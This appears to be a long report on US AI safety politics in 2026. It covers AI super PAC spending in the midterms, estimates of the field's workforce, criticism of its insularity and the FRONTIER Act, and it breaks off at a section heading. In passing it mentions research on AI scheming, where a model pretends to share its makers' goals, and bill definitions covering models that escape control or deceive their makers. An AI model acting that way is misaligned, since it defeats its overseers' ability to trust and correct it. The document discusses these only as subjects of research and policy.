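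The nonprofit can take gifts of any size without naming the donors, then pass money to the super PACs. The super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but they can list the nonprofit as the source. They spend most of the money on advertisements and mailings for or against candidates.

Anthropic announced its contributions publicly. It gave $20 million in February 2026, and by August its total had reached $40 million, plus $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Critics suspect the company of paying for rules that would suit its own business. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, well over its original goal of $50 million. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has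 raised $80 million*, 2026). Most of the $80 million must therefore have come from other donors, and the public cannot find out who all of them are.

Stewart said at the launch that AI oversight "isn't a partisan issue", and in July the network announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress.

### The groups that want to make AI money toxic

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, also attacked the industry's candidates, for different reasons. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from employees of AI companies and from two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls these groups populists because they object mainly to who controls AI and much less to what the technology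 might do by itself. They want candidates to be afraid of taking the industry's money.

They and Public First can easily oppose the same candidate. The two would probably disagree about a law requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic dangers, since it would address Public First's main worry but leave the companies as powerful as before.

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on federal candidates. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and Public First, the populists and their allies spent $44.4 million. These figures come from Transformer's tracker, which pulls new filings from the election commission every six hours (*About This Tracker*). Another tracker, run by the technology writer Molly White, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December and may change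 both totals slightly.

Alexander McCoy had said that AI safety would never match the industry's money. On this count it did, but only because Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. An analysis in The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that by late October only 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. It also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

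### New York, South Carolina, Colorado and Alabama

The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan on 23 June. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for developers of frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the estimate, which is more than Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent on Flynn. Despite that spending and his record in office, Bores came second, as Flynn had.

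Leading the Future didn't gain much from his defeat, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), that one junior member would hardly affect AI law, and that the super PACs were really "sending a message to other candidates". The message from this race was muddled. An ambitious state legislator could conclude either that writing an AI law will bring millions of dollars of attack advertisements, or that voters in the district wanted somebody who favoured AI safety despite the advertisements. Leading the Future did not celebrate, and on the same day a Republican legislator who favours AI safety rules won his primary in Utah, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology-industry group,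 told Fortune (2026) that it was "still pretty early" to judge either side's strategy a success or failure.

The industry spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Leading the Future's super PACs backed the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, with $3.2 million according to the filings in Transformer's tracker and $4.8 million according to press reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters around the country decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them.

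Public First's results are clearest in two House races. In Colorado's 8th district, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen that works mainly on AI regulation, had also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary. In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary. Marques won the primary but lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the legislature had redrawn the district in Republicans' favour. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports these figures.

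### Did the money or the tide decide it?

The rest of Public First's record looks much the same. Besides Rutinel, its winning Democrats included Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote that state's law on frontier AI. Wiener's victory gives the field a member of Congress who already knows the subject well, as it had hoped Flynn would be, though San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any case. The losing Republicans included Marques, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, and Scott Singer in Florida, while Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the one Republican who won.

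Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so any group that backed candidates in both parties would have ended up with a record like this. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*, which matches election filings to results, shows that House Majority PAC, the main Democratic group for House races, put 91% of its general-election money behind winners. Its Senate counterpart put 100% behind winners, while the main Republican groups put 3% and 4%. None of these groups was involved in the fight over AI. Public First's sums were also small by comparison. The same filings show that House Majority PAC spent an average of nearly $5 million on each of its 57 races, about eight times what Public First spent against Evans.

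Florida's 25th district is a slightly better test of whether AI money or party mattered more, because the usual sides were reversed there. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won. If AI money had mattered much and party little, the result should have been more like that in Colorado's 8th, where Public First backed the winner. One race proves very little, but this one suggests that the partisan tide mattered more than AI money.

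All ten candidates the populists targeted in the general election lost, which at first looks like a more striking record. (The total is 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups attacked, is counted twice.) But nine of the ten were Republicans, whose defeats could be explained by a Democratic wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. His defeat is the populists' best evidence of their influence, because the wave can't explain it.

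The claim that the industry wasted its money also needs qualifying. White counted 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of them. The groups spent $74.7 million on losers in those races and $28.3 million on winners. But more than $64 million of the losing money was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race alone, so those totals are weak evidence about AI. Her later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), is more useful for interpreting win rates because it separates safe races from competitive ones. The main cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92%, largely by giving modest sums to candidates who were certain to win. It won 74 out of 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 out of 18 where the result was in doubt. Leading the Future also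 spent most of its general-election money in safe seats, and Gage lists three competitive races it entered and lost.

Primaries should be more informative than general elections, since the candidates belong to the same party and a national swing affects them equally. Leading the Future started well. On the first night, in March, its candidates won two Republican nominations in Texas and one in North Carolina, with $500,000 to $750,000 of support each, while Public First had mixed results, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, cryptocurrency and AI groups spent nearly $20 million in the Illinois Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, 2026). Super PACs can back likely winners in primaries too, so the wins are weak evidence of influence. The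 defeats in Illinois and Manhattan are stronger evidence that heavy spending is not enough to win.

How much voters appeared to care about AI depended on how pollsters asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% named either one when a New York Times/Siena poll asked people to give their most important issue in their own words. These findings are compatible, because many people will agree that a subject matters when a pollster mentions it, even if they were thinking about prices when they arrived to vote. Neither question separated worries about the power used by local data centres from worries about AI escaping human control, and the ballot measures dealt only with data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) notes that Democrats in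 more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Voters may have sent Congress more members who distrust the AI industry, even if those voters never thought about human extinction.

### Support in both parties

Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future replied that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a defeated candidate he had reason to say so, but Leading the Future did bring national attention to a fairly obscure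 state legislator.

Carson's claim is hard to accept for the Republican half of the network, which was supposed to set the network apart. Public First had spent money to build a group of Republicans in Congress who would support AI safety, but most of the Republicans it backed in competitive races will not be in Congress. De La Cruz lost despite more than $1 million of support from groups sceptical of AI. Ricketts kept his seat, but he has more reason to thank the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election, than Public First, which spent only $263,000 on him, in his primary.

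Republicans who look at the spending as a whole will also see that it hurt their party more. By late October, AI-sceptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Some of that money came from the populists, who openly want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry, but a senator who was attacked may not care which group paid. The industry's supporters put $18.5 million behind Republicans and $11 million behind Democrats.

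Some conservative writers already held this view. In September, Doescher (2026) wrote in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* that Democrats were marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI laboratories who wanted regulation. Three weeks after the election, Wilcox (2026) accused Anthropic in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* of campaigning for years to rig the industry's rules in its own interest. These are only opinion columns, but Kremer's members are more likely to read them than anything Public First publishes.

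Still, the results gave Republicans no particular reason to avoid AI safety. Graham, backed by the industry's money, and Marques, backed by Anthropic's, both lost in a year when most Republicans in close races lost regardless of their views on AI. Marques had also won a Republican primary with Public First's help, so his association with the safety side did not stop his own party's voters from nominating him. The field will need support from some Republicans because Democrats won both chambers but not the majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

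## Who works in AI safety policy now, and how do they differ from the earlier communities?

Nobody has precisely counted the workforce that has to win over those Republicans. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed organisations around the world and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two half-time employees count as one. He estimated that by September 2025 there were about 500 FTEs in non-technical AI safety work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, and 600 in technical research. His 2022 estimate for non-technical work was about 100.

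### How many people?

McAleese found organisations with ordinary web searches and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to estimate how many people at each one worked on AI safety, and he calls each estimate an intuitive guess. His table adds up to 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations, while his summary gives 500 at 49, probably because he updated the text but not the table.

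Some of his guesses are too high and others too low. He gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He gave CSET only 20, though it had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021. The table includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. The largest entry, at 50, is the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law. Public officials there, at the UK AI Security Institute (25) and at CAISI (10) make up about one in six of the people he counted.

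McAleese's growth figure is less reliable than his total. He had estimated 100 FTEs for 2022, but 294 of the 489 in his new count are at organisations that already existed by the end of that year. Those organisations have hired people since, but he acknowledged that his new list is also wider than the old one, so some of the fivefold rise comes from the change in coverage. Google Scholar profiles are a rough check that doesn't depend on his list. In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as one of their subjects, and by 2025 there were more than 300. But it is easy to add a label to a profile, and this one became fashionable after ChatGPT.

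The table is a poor guide to Washington because it leaves out RAND, Horizon, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Horizon alone had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026, and adding 80 to the table's 489 would increase it by 16%.

That is only a rough upper bound. The 80 placements accumulated over several years, and Horizon probably had no more than about 35 fellows in post at any one time, the size of its largest class. That many fellows would add 7%. A third of the first class worked on biosecurity instead of AI, and other fellows went to think tanks, where McAleese may already have counted them. But Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time policy jobs, so most of those who finished a placement stayed in the workforce. The calculation also leaves out Horizon's own staff.

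The same fellows make a much bigger difference to a count of Washington alone. The table lists 30 FTEs at CSET and CAISI combined. If two thirds of Horizon's 80 placements were in AI, as in the first class, that is 53 people, more than at both institutions together. Jason Green-Lowe's count from the same year covered only the United States and came to about 258 researchers and advocates. A few hundred people nationwide seems a safe estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact one.

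### What kind of people?

Effective altruists have surveyed their own movement since 2014. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left, and 4.5% leaned right. Their average age was 32.4. Nolan and Forlini remarked that the movement's demographics make it easy to caricature as elitist. The membership is changing slowly. The median age has risen from 25 in 2014 to 31, and women make up a larger share of recent recruits than of early ones.

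The survey is a limited guide to AI policy staff because it counts a donor to malaria charities with no interest in policy the same as a think-tank director, and nobody knows how well its respondents represent the rest of the effective-altruist movement. Even among the most engaged respondents, only 12.8% gave government and policy as their main career strategy. About 3.8% of respondents, or roughly 80 people, lived in Washington, compared with 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area, though Washington's share has been rising. About half of the Washington respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with a quarter of American respondents overall.

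Public biographies are the best records of people in policy programmes. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) contains 28, including ten of senior fellows. Nine of those ten had worked for a government, an armed force or an international body such as UNESCO. Fabio Garcia is a Marine Corps pilot. Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer who served in Iraq, taught philosophy at West Point. Yvette Bourcicot had led work on personnel policy for the Army's 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. In 2010 the field consisted largely of a research institute in California and another in Oxford, and had no obvious opening for any of these fellows.

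The other 18 fellows look more like the older communities. Ten were still students, one of them a second-year undergraduate. Four had worked in a legislature or a national government, including Ethan Chiu, who had been at the House China committee and the Pentagon. Several came from computer science or philosophy, as did many of the first people to worry about AI.

Seven of the 28, or a quarter, mention an earlier programme or student group concerned with AI safety or governance. Severin Field, for example, had been through MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and Calvin Duff took a GovAI fellowship after a decade in the British Foreign Office. In Horizon's first class, three of the 15 fellows, or a fifth, had worked at institutes devoted to long-term dangers. Among the seven founding staff of CSET whom Open Philanthropy described, one had such a tie, if Helen Toner's work at Open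 Philanthropy and GovAI counts. The definitions differ and the numbers are tiny, but people with a recorded tie to the older communities seem to have been a steady minority in these institutions.

People write biographies with future employers in mind, and since FTX collapsed, fellows have had good reason to leave out effective altruism, which none of the 28 mentions. The biographies also don't give age, race or politics, so they can't be compared with the survey item by item. And IAPS accepts fellows from abroad, including a local politician from Potsdam and an Australian civil servant, so its class is a sample of the people the field now attracts, who aren't quite the same as the people who staff it in Washington.

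The survey's figures on political views would worry a Republican chief of staff. If policy fellows shared the movement's politics, a programme would struggle to find many who felt at home in a conservative office. Yet Horizon has placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's count. This is probably partly because it recruits well outside the movement and partly because Republican offices care more about competence than about how a fellow votes.

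### Forum posts and memos

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton, is the most detailed academic account of how the older communities work. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed's team wanted to know how these communities sustain themselves socially and intellectually. She explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, and at who did the work it funded. Many of these people had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

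The study examined four places where the group makes and spreads its ideas, as Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, summarised it:

- web forums and career advice, which bring in new people and tell them what to work on
- forecasts of what AI will be able to do and when
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions, in which donors set a question and pay for the best answers

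A paper by Ahmed and her colleagues opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with overlapping ideas had merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". They expected this community to keep its influence over debates about AI because its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

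The description of how ideas travel is convincing, but the claim of a single community is less secure, partly because the team started with a list of grants from a donor committed to effective altruism. Such a list would naturally include many effective altruists. Even so, some people on it were barely attached to the movement. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) about computer scientists who used the money to get out of teaching for a term and thought of it as just another grant. She also kept meeting people who wore the movement's merchandise and said they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas. She takes this as a sign of how well the community recruits, but it could equally mean that many recruits never adopt the beliefs.

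Who counts as working in AI safety also depends on the definition. Ahmed and her colleagues described AI safety practitioners as people who want to prevent long-term catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the term, quotes this as an example of "The Catastrophic Conception", which leaves out most of the harm that AI already does. McAleese's table covers a broader field and includes 15 FTEs at the AI Now Institute, which is known for its work on present-day harms. Ahmed used to work there, so by McAleese's count she would once have belonged to the field she studied as a critic.

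Most policy staff in Washington do work unlike anything done at the four sites. In the LessWrong post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) advised other AI researchers seeking a first meeting with a congressional office to ask for the aide who handles technology, mention it if they live in the district, and bring a memo of half a page to three pages. A popular LessWrong post may be many times longer, and its readers expect to see every step of the argument.

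| Form of work | Main readers or listeners | How others test it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post or unreviewed paper | Other researchers | Public comments, often within hours | A better argument |
| Forecast | Researchers and donors | Rival forecasts, then events | A date or a probability |
| Prize entry | A panel of judges | Comparison with other entries | New ideas and new people |
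| Memo | One official or member of Congress | Edits and objections, mostly in private | A decision |
| Briefing | Staff from one or more offices | Questions in the room | Understanding and trust |
| Testimony | A committee and the public | Questions from both parties | A record that lawmakers can cite |

Readers of rationalist and effective-altruist forums reward a writer for finding a flaw that everyone else missed, even if it has no practical consequences. A congressional aide preparing for a vote needs a memo that explains what the member can do, who will object, and whether the facts will withstand a journalist's questions. The memo's writer often gets no public credit, because it goes out under someone else's name or is never released. This probably deters some of the people who do best on forums, while career diplomats are probably comfortable with it.

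The two cultures overlap. GovAI's Washington fellows spend three months on research, forecasts reach officials as well as researchers, and LessWrong carries advice on how to get a Horizon fellowship. More importantly, policy memos depend on technical papers. An official can judge whether an export rule is workable, but has to rely on others to judge how likely a model is to deceive its makers. If the technical work is weak, good staff will repeat its mistakes in clearer memos, and those mistakes will reach policy.

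### Is the field too insular?

The argument over the field's insularity is mainly about whether its technical work gets enough outside scrutiny. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports what 17 AI safety experts, interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, saw as their community's mistakes. According to Transformer, their main complaints were that the community relied too much on theory and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said it had put fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image. He pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell people with good motives from people who only want power, because both may do the same things.

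Some of the insularity is social. Bay Area safety researchers often have close friends, colleagues and partners in the AI companies or in the few buildings where most of the nonprofits work. The rest concerns publishing. Many researchers post their results on LessWrong or on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, a person must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic journals and conferences. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers and that they were too busy.

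The drawback is that errors and repetition may go unnoticed. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, keep rediscovering methods already known in language processing. Other researchers have compared work on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' goals, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The researchers who made the comparison want stricter evidence of scheming because they take it seriously.

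In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the main claim, and found none. With so few papers, the true share of alignment papers that mention such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers himself while arguing for a code of practice that would require these checks. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations properly.

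The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he thinks is as long at the frontier of AI as three years elsewhere. It is also quicker to hire someone you know than to vet a stranger. The academic system these researchers left is also in poor shape, and some overworked computer science reviewers now hand papers to ChatGPT. These are decent reasons to publish first and seek review later, but they don't explain why so few of the papers are checked by outsiders afterwards.

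Policy work is less exposed to this criticism, because a think tank that wants a new export rule has to convince officials who have never heard of the Alignment Forum, while companies pay lobbyists to find the holes in its argument. Ahmed is also less critical of the policy side than of the research. On Overthink, she said the community had set up its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which supply material to the media and policymakers. People often ask her whether this distorts such institutions. She says it doesn't, because the community uses them as other groups always have. She is more troubled by how easily the institutions gave way.

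#### Who is missing

The complaint is also about who gets a say. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and started the Frame Fellowship for online creators, told Transformer that a field without people like him cannot design solutions that work for them: "Like, how do you know how I feel?" Polling for the Seismic Foundation found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. But Transformer reports that few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs, so the field draws least on some of the people who would be easiest to persuade.

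Anton Leicht, who opposes a mass movement, concedes part of this. He sees a huge knowledge gap between the small group who think they are insiders and everyone else, and he doubts that people without the background can contribute much to decisions about extinction risk. "I don't have a solution to it," he said. His doubt is reasonable for questions such as how to test a model, but much less so for questions such as how much risk a country should accept for faster growth, where machine learning experts have no special authority.

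### The shortage of generalists

The field has trained people mainly to do research. In the spring of 2026, organisers of its training programmes estimated that more than 20 technical and policy research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They estimated that about seven programmes for other roles, including managers, recruiters, communications staff and founders, would take around 300 people. If the average research fellowship lasts three months, the fellows amount to some 500 to 600 full-time workers over a year, about half the number of people McAleese counted.

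Employers seem to find it easier to hire researchers than other staff. A research vacancy may attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may draw hundreds of applications but at most five people who meet the basic requirements. The organisers blame the career ladder. A young researcher can move from an introductory course to a fellowship to a junior post, gaining a credential at each step, but someone good at running things has to lead a student group and hope that an employer notices. The organisers also argued that the field already had more good policy ideas than people able to carry them out. Green-Lowe had made a similar point about advocates a year earlier.

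The organisers were recruiting for a new three-month residency for generalists, so they had a stake in finding a shortage, and their figures rest partly on private conversations with employers. Much of the shortage also results from their requirement that applicants be strongly committed to the mission and know the field from within, as well as being competent. They accept ordinary professionals for finance, law and personnel roles, but they think programme managers and grantmakers need a background in the field to spot good opportunities.

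That may be right for a grantmaker. For many other jobs, it looks like the same insularity problem, now in hiring. Washington has many people who have run large programmes on a deadline, and the IAPS class shows that some of them are interested in AI. A former Pentagon official can probably learn what alignment means more easily than a 24-year-old researcher can learn to manage 40 people. Remco Zwetsloot had reached a similar view while hiring for CSET. Horizon later took the opposite approach and trained the technical experts, with fair success, but it could rely on host offices to supervise them.

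### The Bay Area and Washington

Most technical safety research happens in the Bay Area and London, far from Congress. In November 2026, after a weekend at Takeoff, an AI policy conference, ethanelasky complained that he and many of his Bay Area colleagues treated Washington, including the content of its laws, as beyond their control. When they discussed the race between AI companies, the conversation would end with somebody calling for more regulation. But several AI bills were before Congress, few voters were following them, and their wording could still change.

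He gave an example from people involved in drafting one such bill. It would create independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government to evaluate AI systems. Some of the conditions they mentioned to him would require these bodies to be for-profit companies, wait before hiring anyone from a leading AI company, and refuse money from funders with ties to one. Those terms might shut out METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known groups that test frontier models. He heard this under a rule that forbids naming the speakers and saw no written draft, so outsiders cannot check it. He found the result ludicrous, though the aim of keeping evaluators independent of the companies is sensible. If his account is accurate, people were writing rules that the leading evaluators could not meet, and a few conversations might have revealed the problem much earlier.

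He suggests that researchers read the bills, form a view and meet a local representative's staff, which he thinks would take several hours in total. He reports that offices working on AI safety bills want to hear from researchers, especially current and former employees of the AI companies. He partly accepts the usual worry about clumsy advocates, and says the effort is less worthwhile for people who are not good at talking to anyone outside technology.

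Geography sets a firmer limit because congressional staff put their own constituents first. A researcher in Berkeley is a constituent of only three of the 535 members of Congress, one representative and two senators. To staff in the other offices, the same person is a visitor from California with a technical background and perhaps an unfamiliar ideology, which may be the harder part to overcome. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

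Researchers who can't get policymakers to listen to them directly can still supply facts to people who can. Aides and think-tank staff need someone to call when a company makes a technical claim they don't understand, and ethanelasky suggests going to Washington, or to AI policy gatherings elsewhere, to become that person. Researchers who live in San Francisco will have a simpler option from January 2027, when Scott Wiener becomes their representative.

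## Did priorities change when the field moved to Washington?

In 2010 the Singularity Institute wanted to have a design for an AI with lasting good motives before anybody built a dangerous one. The bills that ethanelasky wants researchers to read would require audits, incident reports and a reliable way to switch models off. Part of this apparent shift from one enormous goal to several administrative ones is a change of method rather than aim, as the agendas published in between help to show.

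### What entered the agenda and what dropped out

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda kept the Singularity Institute's original worry and added totalitarianism, war and a question about ideal institutions. But it gave congressional aides no more material for a bill than the institute's papers had.

By 2024, aides had proposals they could use. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked Congress to create a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. It began by asking whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new ability in its model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. That question can worry readers who have no opinion about superintelligence.

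80,000 Hours' career guide *The US AI policy landscape* connects the old fears to the new policy requests. Readers choose the danger that worries them most, then work backwards to a policy that might reduce it. Someone who fears an AI takeover might work on requiring companies to test powerful systems before release, or on funding research to make those systems easier to audit. Someone more worried about terrorists might work on liability rules or insurance. The fear of losing control of AI is still in the guide, but it is now a reason for choosing a job, and the job itself may involve policy work on subjects such as insurance.

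Export controls on chips are one of the clearest additions to the field's priorities. They appeal both to officials who want the United States to stay ahead of China and to researchers who want fewer competitors in the AI race. The two groups can campaign together for years before discovering that they disagree about how the United States should use its lead.

Dafoe's question about ideal institutions has almost disappeared, probably because nobody can turn it into a bill. His concern about totalitarianism also gets little attention. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on the most advanced AI models, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. That definition would not cover a government that first changed the law and then used AI to make itself impossible to remove.

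Advocates also no longer ask legislators to help solve alignment, except through research grants. But Yudkowsky's low opinion of legislation in 2008 depended on his expectation that AI's abilities would jump suddenly, and the public reports he sketched for a slower world are close to what the transparency bills of 2026 require. Someone with the same values as in 2008 could therefore conclude that AI has developed more gradually than Yudkowsky expected and ask Congress for audits. Whether these modest requests betray the original concern depends largely on whether that conclusion is right.

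### The worry that influence changes aims

80,000 Hours had spent most of its existence helping people compare causes, but in 2025 it decided to concentrate on AI. One effective altruist warned on the movement's forum that this amounted to announcing that the comparison was finished.

The essayist argues that organisations need conventional credibility to influence AI policy, and that they earn it by working on ordinary, lower-stakes questions. They plan to use their influence on existential risk once a clear opportunity appears. Meanwhile, they hire people who never shared that aim, and their leaders have fewer occasions to think about it. In a competitive field like policy, in the essayist's view, it takes effort to remember that the ordinary work was meant to serve that aim. When the opportunity comes, the organisation may be strong enough to take it but no longer want to. The essayist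 compared this to a young idealist who enters politics and makes one compromise after another.

The evidence in the essay is mostly personal. The author described an introductory AI course whose summary of risks listed discrimination, copyright, exploited workers and faulty driverless cars before catastrophe. The author had also met graduates of the course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. Another example, a retreat where few people were vegetarian and talk of giving money away drew little interest, was partly fictional. The author thought most of the compromises had been sensible so far.

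A commenter made the argument more useful by separating three ways it could go wrong:

- **Endless preparation.** People keep their original aim but never judge that they have enough influence to start using it. There is always another contact to make, and the decisive period passes.
- **Gradual change of values.** Each small compromise makes the next one easier. The commenter borrowed a parable by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill, and then has less reason to refuse the next pill. An organisation can change in the same way if new staff shift its culture and the people most worried about extinction leave.
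- **Seeking a new audience's approval.** Among effective altruists, a person gains status by reducing existential risk. Among officials, the same person gains it by having something clever to say about this month's controversy, and may follow the approval without noticing.

The commenter guessed that the desire for approval was the most common of these. The essayist thought all three were happening and reinforcing each other.

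80,000 Hours doesn't fit the list well, because it moved towards AI, the cause its critics thought it might lose sight of. The essayist complained that "AI safety" covers everything from preventing extinction to stopping petty scams. An adviser who no longer compares causes may also stop asking which of these goals a particular job would help with.

#### The case for starting small

The usual reply is that making small requests builds the ability to win larger ones. The career guide advises beginners to take a job that will teach them how officials make policy and introduce them to useful people, even if the job has nothing to do with AI. They can then move to one with more direct influence. According to the guide, major changes will come in short bursts, when an event puts a subject at the top of the agenda. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six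 weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned almost immediately to people who had worked on biosecurity for years.

The guide partly addresses the danger of endless preparation by advising readers to move into AI work sooner if they expect the most important decisions within three to five years. But each reader still has to decide when to stop preparing, and the commenter expected people to get that judgement wrong.

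ethanelasky adds that relationships aren't enough and that somebody has to have an ambitious bill written before the crisis. He names the Center for AI Policy's model law, a draft by ControlAI and MIRI's treaty as candidates, and wants more public argument about which is best.

### Four bills from 2026

Members of Congress introduced or announced several AI safety bills in 2026, and four of them give a fair idea of the range. The field did not control the bills' wording, so they are better evidence of how its requests end up in legislation than of what people in the field privately want.

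#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill grew out of one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

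The duties grow with the size of the developer, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. The very largest must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

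The definition of catastrophe has a low threshold. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property, if the model helped somebody make a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaped control. The definition does not distinguish between an accident with 51 victims and human extinction.

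Under the bill, assessors would judge safeguards acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh them. An assessor who counted future generations as Bostrom does might fail almost every frontier model, because even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh nearly any benefit. The same models might pass under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

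The coverage also has a clear weakness, because the official in charge can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

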